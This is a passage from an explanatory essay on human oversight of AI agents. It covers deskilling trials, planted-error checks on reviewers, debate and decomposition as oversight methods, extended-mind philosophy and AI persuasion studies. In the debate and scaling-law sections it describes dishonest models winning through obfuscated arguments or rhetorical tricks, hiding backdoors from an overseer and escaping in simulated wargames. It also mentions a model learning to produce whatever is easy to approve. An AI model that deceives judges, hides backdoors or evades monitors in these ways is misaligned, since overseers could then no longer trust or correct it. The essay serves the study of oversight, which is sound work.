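Anthropic's automatic check creates a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. A developer will therefore stop seeing routine requests but still get those that follow repeated blocks. She may give them more attention because they are rare, but she will have had less practice at telling a dangerous command from a harmless one.

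### A lost ability or a missing tool?

People usually do worse when they lose a useful tool, but this alone doesn't show that the tool has harmed them. A short-sighted driver, for example, drives worse without her glasses even though wearing them hasn't reduced her driving skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of dependence on a tool from a change in the person who used it.

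Suppose the developer catches 90% of bugs with an AI critic, and 60% on a day when it is offline. To interpret the drop, one needs a comparable developer who spent the same months working without a critic. Write $A$ for the first developer's accuracy with the tool, $U_1$ for her accuracy without it, and $U_0$ for the unaided accuracy of her colleague. The drop then has two parts:

$$A - U_1 = (A - U_0) + (U_0 - U_1)$$

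If the colleague catches 60%, then $U_0 - U_1$ is zero, and the whole drop is due to the missing tool. If the colleague catches 75%, 15 of the 30 points come from the missing tool and the other 15 from a difference between the two people. That difference may be skill the developer never gained rather than skill she lost, because the colleague may have improved in the meantime, so comparing the developer with her own past would not be enough.

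The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy at several medical centres by Budzyń and colleagues. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that endoscopists working without AI detected fewer adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, after they had routinely used AI to help find them than before. The absence of the tool can't explain the drop, because the study compared work done without AI in both periods. It also examined practising specialists, whereas most experiments use students or crowd workers. But the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload over the same period could also have reduced detection. The result makes loss of skill among experts a serious possibility, but it doesn't show that AI caused it.

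### What happened when researchers took the assistant away

Randomised trials deal with this problem by assigning the assistant at random. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people through Prolific for three trials, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each trial, half or slightly more of the participants had a GPT-5 assistant. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and get the right one. After 5 to 12 problems, depending on the trial, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone got three more problems to do on their own. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on being right.

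| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first trial, Liu and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the assistant could solve enough problems by copying its answers. As a result, the researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more people who were weak at math in the AI group. In the second trial, they selected people by a test taken before anyone had help. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

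Part of the remaining gap comes from unwillingness to try. In the second trial, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted (71 out of 90), compared with about 83% for the others (77 out of 93). If they had attempted as many problems as the others and solved the extra ones at the others' rate, the 6-point gap would have been roughly 3.5 points. By the same calculation, skipping also accounts for a little under half of the gap in the other two trials.

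Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. They add that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of. For a reviewer, giving up sooner could be as damaging as forgetting something, because some outputs are tedious to check, like the nested logical expressions in the study by Xu and colleagues.

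The decline was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems in the second trial, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had the assistant. This gap may not be due to asking for hints, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who had it but reported not using it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group that never had it, although both groups had practised unaided. They were evidently different to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too.

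All this happened within about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately. Adults are unlikely to lose their grasp of fractions that quickly. The people with the assistant more likely missed practice that the others got and became less willing to make an effort. We don't know whether such effects build up over months of use or disappear by the next morning.

Longer studies in education give mixed results. In a trial with roughly 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students' practice scores rose by 48%, but they did 17% worse than the other students in a later exam without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that the drop in exam scores is sensitive to the statistical method. Students who used a tutor designed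 to support learning also had higher practice scores, and their exam scores showed no detectable difference.

In a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the gain was concentrated among participants who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. So assistance doesn't always weaken its users, and how they use it seems to matter, although participants in this trial too chose for themselves how to use it.

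### Programmers who learn with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the trial closest to a code reviewer's work. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. One group had an assistant built on GPT-4o, and the other had only documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library's concepts, reading code and debugging, which Shen and Tamkin regard as skills needed to supervise AI.

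The Decoder reports that the engineers with the assistant scored around 50% and the others around 65%. Anthropic's summary calls the difference 17%, which fits these scores better as percentage points than as a proportion. The engineers with the assistant took about 23 minutes over the tasks, compared with 25 for the others, a saving that could be due to chance. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, and those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

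The documentation group ran into errors and had to fix them, which is presumably how they learned to debug. The result is more relevant to oversight than those of the mathematics trials, because someone who can't read or debug code that uses Trio would struggle to review it. But the trial was small, and it tested people on a library they had first used that day. It also measured how well they understood the code and didn't ask them to find mistakes in an agent's work.

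### Losing a skill and never acquiring one

These engineers had never learned to use Trio, while the endoscopists could already find adenomas. The term "deskilling" covers both situations, but their consequences differ.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people develop abilities by attempting something, failing and revising, and that studying finished products is no substitute. On this theory, a skill might fail to form when an AI system does the attempting and revising, because the learner gets a correct result without the experience that would have made her competent. The argument is theoretical, and it leaves room for ways of working with AI in which the learner still does the attempting.

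An experienced developer whose debugging is rusty still knows what debugging involves, and may notice that she is getting slower at it. A new colleague who has always delegated debugging to AI has no earlier performance to compare with. A company could also overlook the problem for years, because its review process would look sound until the senior staff who learned their trade before the AI arrived had left.

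Trainees can also learn an AI system's errors. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Vicente and colleagues in which medical trainees received advice from an AI system with a systematic bias. Later, working alone, the trainees made the same biased decisions, although they were slightly more accurate than others on cases where the AI had been right. This may be worse for oversight than forgetting a skill, because a reviewer who has learned the tool's mistake will agree with the tool when it makes that mistake, and her average score may not reveal the problem.

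### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", weakening both attention and skill. A person who supervises an agent has to follow a long plan, judge each step as an expert would, and foresee what might go wrong. Agents take over much of the searching, comparing and doubting that exercises these abilities, and they seldom need correction, so the overseer becomes passive, loses track of what is happening, and then approves more than she should.

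Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train the next model on a reviewer's careless approvals, it may learn to produce whatever is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next round of oversight worse. They present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while they are under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that explanations are useful only to people who still have the capacities that using agents wears down. That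 reply works only if the damage is as large as Mitchell and colleagues believe.

Most of their evidence concerns people who use AI to write, learn or make decisions. They treat the user and the overseer as the same person, which is realistic for coding agents, but using and overseeing are different activities. An engineer who reads the result closely, asks why it works and traces how it could fail is practising the skills that oversight needs, while one who hands over the task and accepts the result gets no practice. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that delegation degrades the overseer than the claim that oversight does.

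None of the studies described here followed reviewers for months and then tested whether they caught fewer of an AI system's mistakes. Only Anthropic's experiment had people decide whether to approve an agent's actions and counted how many bad ones they stopped. It lasted one session, and the testers were users interrupted mid-task, not professional reviewers. The learning trials measured how well people did the work themselves.

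A trial of long-term use would randomly assign reviewers to work with or without an AI assistant for half a year, then give both groups the same assistant and the same cases, some with known errors. If the long-term users caught fewer errors, they would have lost, or failed to gain, something that oversight needs.

### Planted errors, practice and rest

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies. To protect attention, they suggest reserving approvals for decisions that need human judgement, presenting related actions together, and scheduling breaks and shared shifts. To protect skill, they want overseers to regularly do the underlying task without AI, or to rotate between assisted and unassisted work. The person who approves an output should also not benefit from its approval.

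They also propose planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This makes it practical to measure the reviewer's detection rate. Suppose the developer checks 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. In a month of 20 working days, she sees about four harmful actions, and nobody finds out about the ones she misses until later, if at all. If her employer plants one error in every 50 actions, she sees 80 that month. If she catches 60 of them, her detection rate is 75%, give or take about ten points, and a fall to 40% would be obvious. The employer could respond with a break, a change of task or more training.

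Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch similar errors. A reviewer who spots crude deletions may still miss a subtle double refund, and she may learn to recognise the planted cases. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people take over a review and how often they disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. A reviewer who knows she is being timed could also game the measure by leaving a file open without reading it.

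When reviewers practice without AI, their employer gives up the tool's help for that time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this practice to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that institutions should require it instead of relying on good intentions. We don't yet know how much practice a code reviewer or a radiologist would need. Mitchell and colleagues draw their remedies from research on automation and human attention, and some are new proposals, so the remedies' effect on people who oversee agents still needs to be tested.

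### Skills that people could afford to lose

Not every skill is worth this effort to preserve. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite research in which handing mental work to an external resource is a sensible adaptation, and philosophers who reject unaided performance as the only legitimate standard. People already leave long division to calculators, and even Lin and colleagues would let programmers forget syntax. An editor can recognise a weak chapter without being able to write a good novel, so it is too strong to claim as a general rule, as the World Economic Forum article does, that oversight is only a formality once the overseer can no longer do the work unaided.

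Liu and colleagues raise a problem for this reply. People may be able to leave fractions to a calculator, but children who never master them have trouble with algebra. So a learner can need a skill in order to build others, even if adults who already have it can do without it.

The effect depends largely on whether people can still judge work after they lose the ability to do it. Hallsworth observes that weavers who no longer made cloth by hand could still tell good cloth from bad, and that typesetters kept their eye for layout after machines took over the setting. He suspects that AI may be different because it takes over the judging as well. Those weavers had also learned by weaving. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the engineers with an assistant did worse on a quiz about reading and debugging code, skills used as much for judging code as for producing it. Experienced developers can probably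 forget syntax with little risk, but reviewers who have never debugged a program may not have had the chance to form the judgement they need.

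## When a review is split into small steps, what is left for a person to judge?

A reviewer who is tired or out of practice might still do well if she had less to judge. Two proposals would reduce her role. *Decomposition* breaks a hard question into smaller ones until a person can answer each one. In *debate*, two AI models argue about the answer until their disagreement narrows to a single point, which a person then checks.

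### A tree of small questions

Suppose someone asks whether the online shop's new code can pay a customer the same refund twice. A model could split this into two questions:

- Does the bank ignore a repeated request if it has the same reference number as the first?
- Does the new code use the same reference number for every attempt?

A reviewer can answer the first question from one paragraph of the bank's documentation and the second from a few lines of code. The customer gets one refund if both answers are yes, but may get two if either is no. Nobody has to read all six files, and two people could answer one question each without speaking to each other.

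Bigger questions need more rounds of splitting, and each round multiplies the number of small questions. If every question splits into ten, four rounds produce 10,000. Splitting makes each judgement easier, but people can't make all of them, so somebody or something has to choose which of the small questions a person looks at.

### Arguing down to one point

In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, an opponent makes that choice. In the refund case, the model that wrote the code would defend it and a second model would attack it. The attacker claims that the program pays twice when the bank answers late. The defender replies that the bank ignores repeated requests with the same reference number, and quotes the documentation. The attacker accepts this but says that the code creates a new number for each attempt, and points to the line. The judge reads the line and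 decides who is right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate over a pull request. The debate ends with the judge checking which version of a library the live system uses, which she can do in a moment without understanding the rest of the change.

Developers would train the models by rewarding whichever one the judge picks as the winner, which gives each an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The method relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

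### How many human judgements a debate needs

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved that the number of human judgements needed to settle a debate doesn't have to grow with the amount of work under review. One of their examples is a legal contract. Under their assumptions, a person could judge the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

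The simplest version of the proof uses a debate with three steps:

1. The first model writes out all of its reasoning, including its predictions of what a person would say wherever the reasoning depends on human judgement.
2. The second model either accepts this or points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, the second model wins, and otherwise the first one does.

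If the first model got every step right, no objection can succeed. If its conclusion is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an opponent that checks every step will find it. So a truthful model can always win, however long the reasoning is.

A later paper counts everything the judge reads, including the directions to the disputed step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that for a calculation with $s$ elementary steps, a judge needs to read at most

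$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or yes-or-no digits. The logarithm is the length of the step's address, and the other three bits are the step's result and its two inputs. For about a million steps, this comes to 20 + 3 = 23 bits. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models would be anywhere near as efficient.

The 2023 results allow for limited computing power but have demanding assumptions of their own. The models must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. They must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the judge must be able to question separate copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers.

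Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the 2023 proof to judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, a model reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study as badly flawed and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If its opponent objects, human raters examine the study. The first model wins if the share of raters who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

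A dishonest model could shift 1,000 predictions by a tenth of a percentage point each. Nobody would notice any single shift, but together they could reverse the conclusion. The proof therefore assumes that if every probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by at most $K\delta$. Under this assumption, the number of human judgements depends on $K^2$ and not on the length of the work.

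It can still be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol, even $K = 1$ requires

$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 20 \text{ million}$$

human judgements to settle one objection. Constants in proofs are usually generous, and a version that the researchers verified by computer uses different ones, so this isn't an estimate of what a real debate would cost. But the theorem promises only that the number stays fixed as the work grows, and a fixed number can be too large to be practical.

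Under these assumptions, the judge has to understand one step and judge it correctly, or at least as people in general would. She no longer has to find the flaw, remember the whole contract or stay alert through thousands of harmless steps.

Judging even a small step can require looking at more than the step itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) includes a case in which an AI model judged a debate about a correct program. The program had passed all ten tests, and both debaters had accurately described how it worked, but the judge rejected it. Its stated reason was that one line could overwrite the last item in a list, which the line directly above made impossible. A person who looked only at the disputed line could easily make the same mistake.

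### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest model can also win when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose it claims that a number is prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it. It splits the claim into parts, saying that the first range of numbers contains no divisor, the second contains none, and so on. If the number is 8,633, the model's opponent can point to the range that contains 89, since 89 × 97 = 8,633.

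A quick test can show that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime without showing what divides it, and nobody knows a practical way to find the divisors of the hardest such numbers. The opponent then knows that one of the dishonest model's claims is false but not which one. It picks a range, the dishonest model splits that range again, and so on until one candidate divisor is left. The judge checks it, correctly finds that it doesn't divide the number, and rules for the dishonest model.

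Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose unplanned in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020. Being better at answering small questions wouldn't help the judge. She would have to set the ranges aside and ask whether there was a better way to settle the matter, such as the quick test.

Prover-estimator debate, the method in the same paper, tries to solve the problem by having the opponent estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. The first model then has to show that one of the estimates is too high or too low. If one claim in ten is false and neither model can tell which, the opponent can give each a 10% chance of being false. The first model can't point to an estimate that is far off, so it gains very little by lying.

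The drawback is that some true arguments also lose. An honest model can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. "Most studies find that this drug works" is stable if two thirds of them do, because the conclusion still holds if a few turn out to be flawed. An argument that needs 50 claims all to be true is much less stable, since a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 50% doubt about the whole. Arguments that code is safe often have this form, because one bad line is enough to make a program pay a refund twice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model could supply many overlapping tests, so that the case doesn't depend on any one of them. A July 2026 revision of their paper corrected its definition of stability and an error that the definition had caused in the main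 theorem.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They show that a single model can sometimes prove its work to a person who checks only a sample of the human judgements it relied on, provided the conclusion can survive some wrong judgements. Suppose that the result would change only if more than 5% of those judgements were wrong. If wrong judgements had changed the result, a person who checked 60 at random would have at least a 95% chance of finding one, because the chance of missing them all is at most $0.95^{60}$, or about 0.046. The full protocol also verifies that the model asked the right questions. The method wouldn't protect the shop, where a single wrong answer about the reference number changes the result.

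### How well people judge debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of early experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about long texts. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

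Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people, using claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. For one of these developments, the judges had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported early research. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with a true general belief about the topic, and the rest with a false one. For comparison, another group questioned a single model that argued for one of the two answers, whether or not that answer was right.

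| What the judges did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one model | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with more weight for confident judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading the debates clearly led some people to better answers, but as a group they started below the 50% expected from guessing and still got more than 40% of answers wrong afterward. Judging from the percentages, there were about 90 judges in the debate group and 80 in the group that questioned one model. With groups of that size, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

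The votes came from a reanalysis of existing judgements, not from separate experiments. They suggest that combining several independent judgements is more useful than having the judges talk. In groups that discussed the debate after reading it, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Judges also had some idea of when they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges who had read a debate on the same claim. With weaker AI models as judges, debate helped in some cases and hurt in others.

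A debater can also try to win by manipulating the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side padded its case, used needless jargon, relied on fallacies, or kept returning to a fact it had introduced early on. These rhetorical tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever suspect it was accusing.

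Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick influenced at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and a model trained on thousands of human verdicts might find better tricks.

Only 30% of the judges could say afterwards which side had used a trick. Of those who could, 48% had sided with that side, compared with 63% of the others. Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%, compared with 41%). But the speaking order was fixed within each story and there were only four stories, so this difference may partly reflect how hard each mystery was.

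The judges' focus also seems to have mattered. Among those who explained their decision, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive. The stories may also explain some of this difference, if the physical evidence was more revealing in the easier ones. If the difference holds up, the judge of a debate has to recognise which facts bear on the verdict, as well as check facts.

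### Questions that stay hard after the split

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a question that, unlike a detective story, has no known solution. In its scenario, AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable AI system is safe to use. The research has to end in an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody can find out by releasing the system and watching it, so people have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

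Decomposition would divide this estimate into smaller questions, such as how relevant a certain experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new system. That question is narrow, but there is no agreed method for answering it, and experts may well disagree. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing proposals assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to every small question. They still think splitting is worthwhile if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but it is unknown whether they are easier in this kind of research.

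The answers also have to be combined. In the refund example, this took simple logic, because the customer was safe if both answers were yes. But evidence about scheming comes as probabilities, which may depend on each other. Suppose ten studies all find no sign of scheming, and each would miss scheming 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make them all miss it. Then the chance that all ten would miss it is at least 5%, thousands of times higher, even if every study was carried out correctly.

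Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two studies use the same technique. Others are hidden, and studies can be connected as a group even when no two of them seem related. Research by AI agents may have more connections than research by people, because the agents share training data and may share mistakes. Asking an agent to pick the few most important studies would make it easier to combine the results, but people would then have to trust the agent's judgment of what is important.

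This argument concerns a form of research that barely exists yet, and Bowkis and colleagues support it with examples rather than a test of how badly people combine such evidence. The arithmetic still holds, so a reviewer can answer every small question correctly and still reach a badly wrong conclusion.

### Does a sense of the whole survive?

Some critics believe that decomposition also loses knowledge that nobody can write down. An experienced developer might distrust the refund change at first sight because it resembles others that have gone wrong. If she can't say what worries her, she can't ask someone else to check it. The people who answer the small questions won't share her worry, because each of them sees too little of the change. On this view, a judgement becomes distorted as it passes through many assistants, even if they all mean well. Better instructions wouldn't help much, because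 people get such knowledge from doing the work and dealing with the consequences.

Defenders accept that people have a great deal of tacit knowledge, but doubt that an AI system needs to share it to be safe. They think a system that is really trying to do what people want would rarely make a mistake that is both subtle and catastrophic. For example, it might misjudge how apologetic a refund email should sound and annoy some customers without doing serious damage.

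Both sides can agree that narrow tasks, such as proving a theorem, don't depend on this kind of knowledge. They disagree about whether broad tasks, such as running a company, can be divided into narrow ones without losing something important, and about how common disastrous honest mistakes would be.

Xu and colleagues' experiment gives the critics some support, because splitting transcripts into subtasks produced a wrong answer on every transcript that might contain deception. But a model chose the subtasks, and better ones might have kept the suspicious behaviour in view. A fairer test would have experts choose the subtasks, then show some reviewers the whole case and others only the pieces. Researchers would count the errors each group missed, especially kinds of error that nobody had thought to ask about.

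### When the system is far more capable than its overseer

Decomposition and debate are meant for systems that outperform the people overseeing them, so it matters how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with language models on both sides. In four games, one model played an overseer and another tried to get past it. The researchers gave the models Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's score in a game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

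$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same score as its opponent wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if it is 200 points behind and 9% of the time if it is 400 points behind.

A gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. The next table shows the overseer's estimated chance of success when the other model is 400 points ahead in general ability.

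| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot code with a hidden harmful function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps check the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of four stages succeeds 90% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 66% of the time. According to Engels and colleagues, the success rates fall further when the system is stronger still.

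Debate looks much the best, but a judge guessing at random would pick the right debater half the time. More encouragingly, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped attackers more than it helped overseers. Stronger attackers were better at writing backdoors that worked, but not at hiding them.

No people took part, so the percentages don't apply directly to human overseers, but the mathematical model behind them is still useful for thinking about human capacities. In the model, ability in a game rises with general ability only up to a certain level, as in noughts and crosses, where two excellent players always draw. Decomposition and debate are meant to give people tasks that they already do about as well as anyone could, such as checking whether two reference numbers match, at which a professor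 of mathematics is hardly better than a shop assistant. The method becomes unreliable when the remaining question has no such ceiling, because the advantage of a more capable system over the person judging it could then keep growing.

### What the person still has to do

The ability to answer the smallest questions is the least demanding of the capacities people still need. The person must know enough to understand the disputed line or paragraph, be careful enough to check the line above it, and be able to resist a confident tone. A company might give this work to people who could not review the whole change, and could have several of them vote on the answer.

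Judging relevance requires more than answering each question correctly. When a model divides a review into questions, someone has to notice if the important one is missing. The shop's developer can do this because she knows how refunds go wrong. A colleague without that knowledge might answer every question on the list correctly and not notice that the list was incomplete. In a debate, the opponent should raise the missing point, but the judge still has to see why it matters, and a skilled opponent can hide it among points that don't matter.

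Somebody also has to see how the parts fit together. Suppose one person confirms that the bank ignores repeated requests with the same reference number, but only for 24 hours. Another confirms that the code always reuses the number. Both answers are correct, and if the tree records only a yes or a no for each, the refund will be marked safe. But if the program keeps retrying for three days, the customer could still get the money twice. The person who combines the answers has to notice that reusing the number prevents a second payment only within the bank's 24-hour limit.

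Only the first of the three has been tested much on people. Support for the other two comes mostly from argument and a few suggestive results, such as the detective stories. Fewer people would need these two capacities than need them today, since one expert could design and reassemble a review that dozens of others helped to carry out. But those others would work on single lines and paragraphs, which would prepare them poorly to take over the expert's job.

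## Is a capacity still redundant when the tool that replaces it is an AI?

People often hand abilities over to tools and seldom regret it. Drivers with satellite navigation forget routes, and accountants with spreadsheets stop adding up columns in their heads. If an AI assistant is a tool like these, a reviewer who can no longer do its work herself may have lost nothing that matters. Some philosophers go further and argue that a tool can become part of its user's mind.

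### A notebook that works as a memory

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. He looks up the Museum of Modern Art, reads that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. A woman called Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. On their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and the notebook is part of his mind.

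They don't claim this for everything a person can look up. Otto's notebook qualifies because of four features:

- He rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is essential. They think a pocket calculator could qualify if its owner always had it to hand. They think another person could too, such as an accountant whom a client trusts enough.

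An AI critic can easily have the first two features. The third, automatic acceptance, is a problem because it means the reviewer is no longer checking the critic's verdicts. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street, so he believes this and walks there. Ordinary memories can be wrong too, so the mistake doesn't count against their theory, but it shows that a tool can be part of someone's mind without being safe to rely on.

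The last feature also matters. Otto had considered and accepted everything in his notebook, but when a critic approves a code change that an agent wrote this morning, no one has considered the change before.

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) applies the idea to AI. It defines a *cognitive extender* as something outside a person that is coupled to her in a way that enables or improves her thinking, and whose benefit disappears when she no longer has it. She may end up worse off than before if her own ability has withered. The paper distinguishes extension from outsourcing, where she hands over a whole task and gets back the result, and from internalising, where she learns the tool's method and stops needing the tool.

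For example, someone translating a novel can outsource the job by feeding the text into a program and accepting whatever comes out. But if they know a little of both languages and work through the novel with the program, they can tell where the program fails and correct the nonsense. Together, the person and the program may translate much better than either could alone.

By this standard, a lot of AI-assisted review is outsourcing, because the critic reads the whole change and returns a list of comments. A developer who questions the critic about particular lines comes closer to extension. But the translator in the example succeeds because she knows some of both languages. The program reduces how much she needs to know without making that knowledge redundant.

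As Hernández-Orallo and Vold also point out, people can write well with a pen without knowing how it works, but they can see when it runs dry. An AI assistant's output usually looks the same whether the assistant has succeeded or failed.

### What makes a calculator safe to rely on

Four features make it safe to hand arithmetic over to a calculator. Its errors are stable, so a test today is good evidence of how it will perform tomorrow. Its results are easy to check. It doesn't influence its user's judgement by arguing for its answers. And its failures are unrelated to the mistakes it helps people find. For example, a faulty key has nothing to do with why a bookkeeper entered the wrong figure.

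AI critics have less stable errors. A new version may fail in new ways, and the same version does better on some kinds of material than on others. When Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's critic on known bugs, it found a larger share of them in code written by people than in code written by Codex. Its performance also fell more on Codex's code when it was given less computing effort. A company that measured its critic while people wrote most of the code would therefore overestimate its performance once agents had taken over the coding.

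Some of what an assistant produces is easy to check. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, software confirmed that each quotation appeared on the page it came from. Comments on code are harder to check. In a talk in November 2025, Trębacz said that OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the critic, and that it was still very hard to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. She said that several times she had thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of work that it was right.

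Somebody could at least investigate those comments. If the critic raises no objection to a change, the only way to check whether it missed a problem is to review the change again.

### An assistant that can argue

Unlike a calculator, an AI assistant can give reasons for its answer, and AI systems have become very good at using reasons to change people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people talked by text with an AI system or a person. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best of them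 could win £1,000.

The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved them further. The table shows the AI's lead over different groups, including debaters who returned for a second experiment after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Limits on the AI | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | None | 8.2 |
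| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | None | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | None | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | None | 4.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Human message length and speed | 0.0 |

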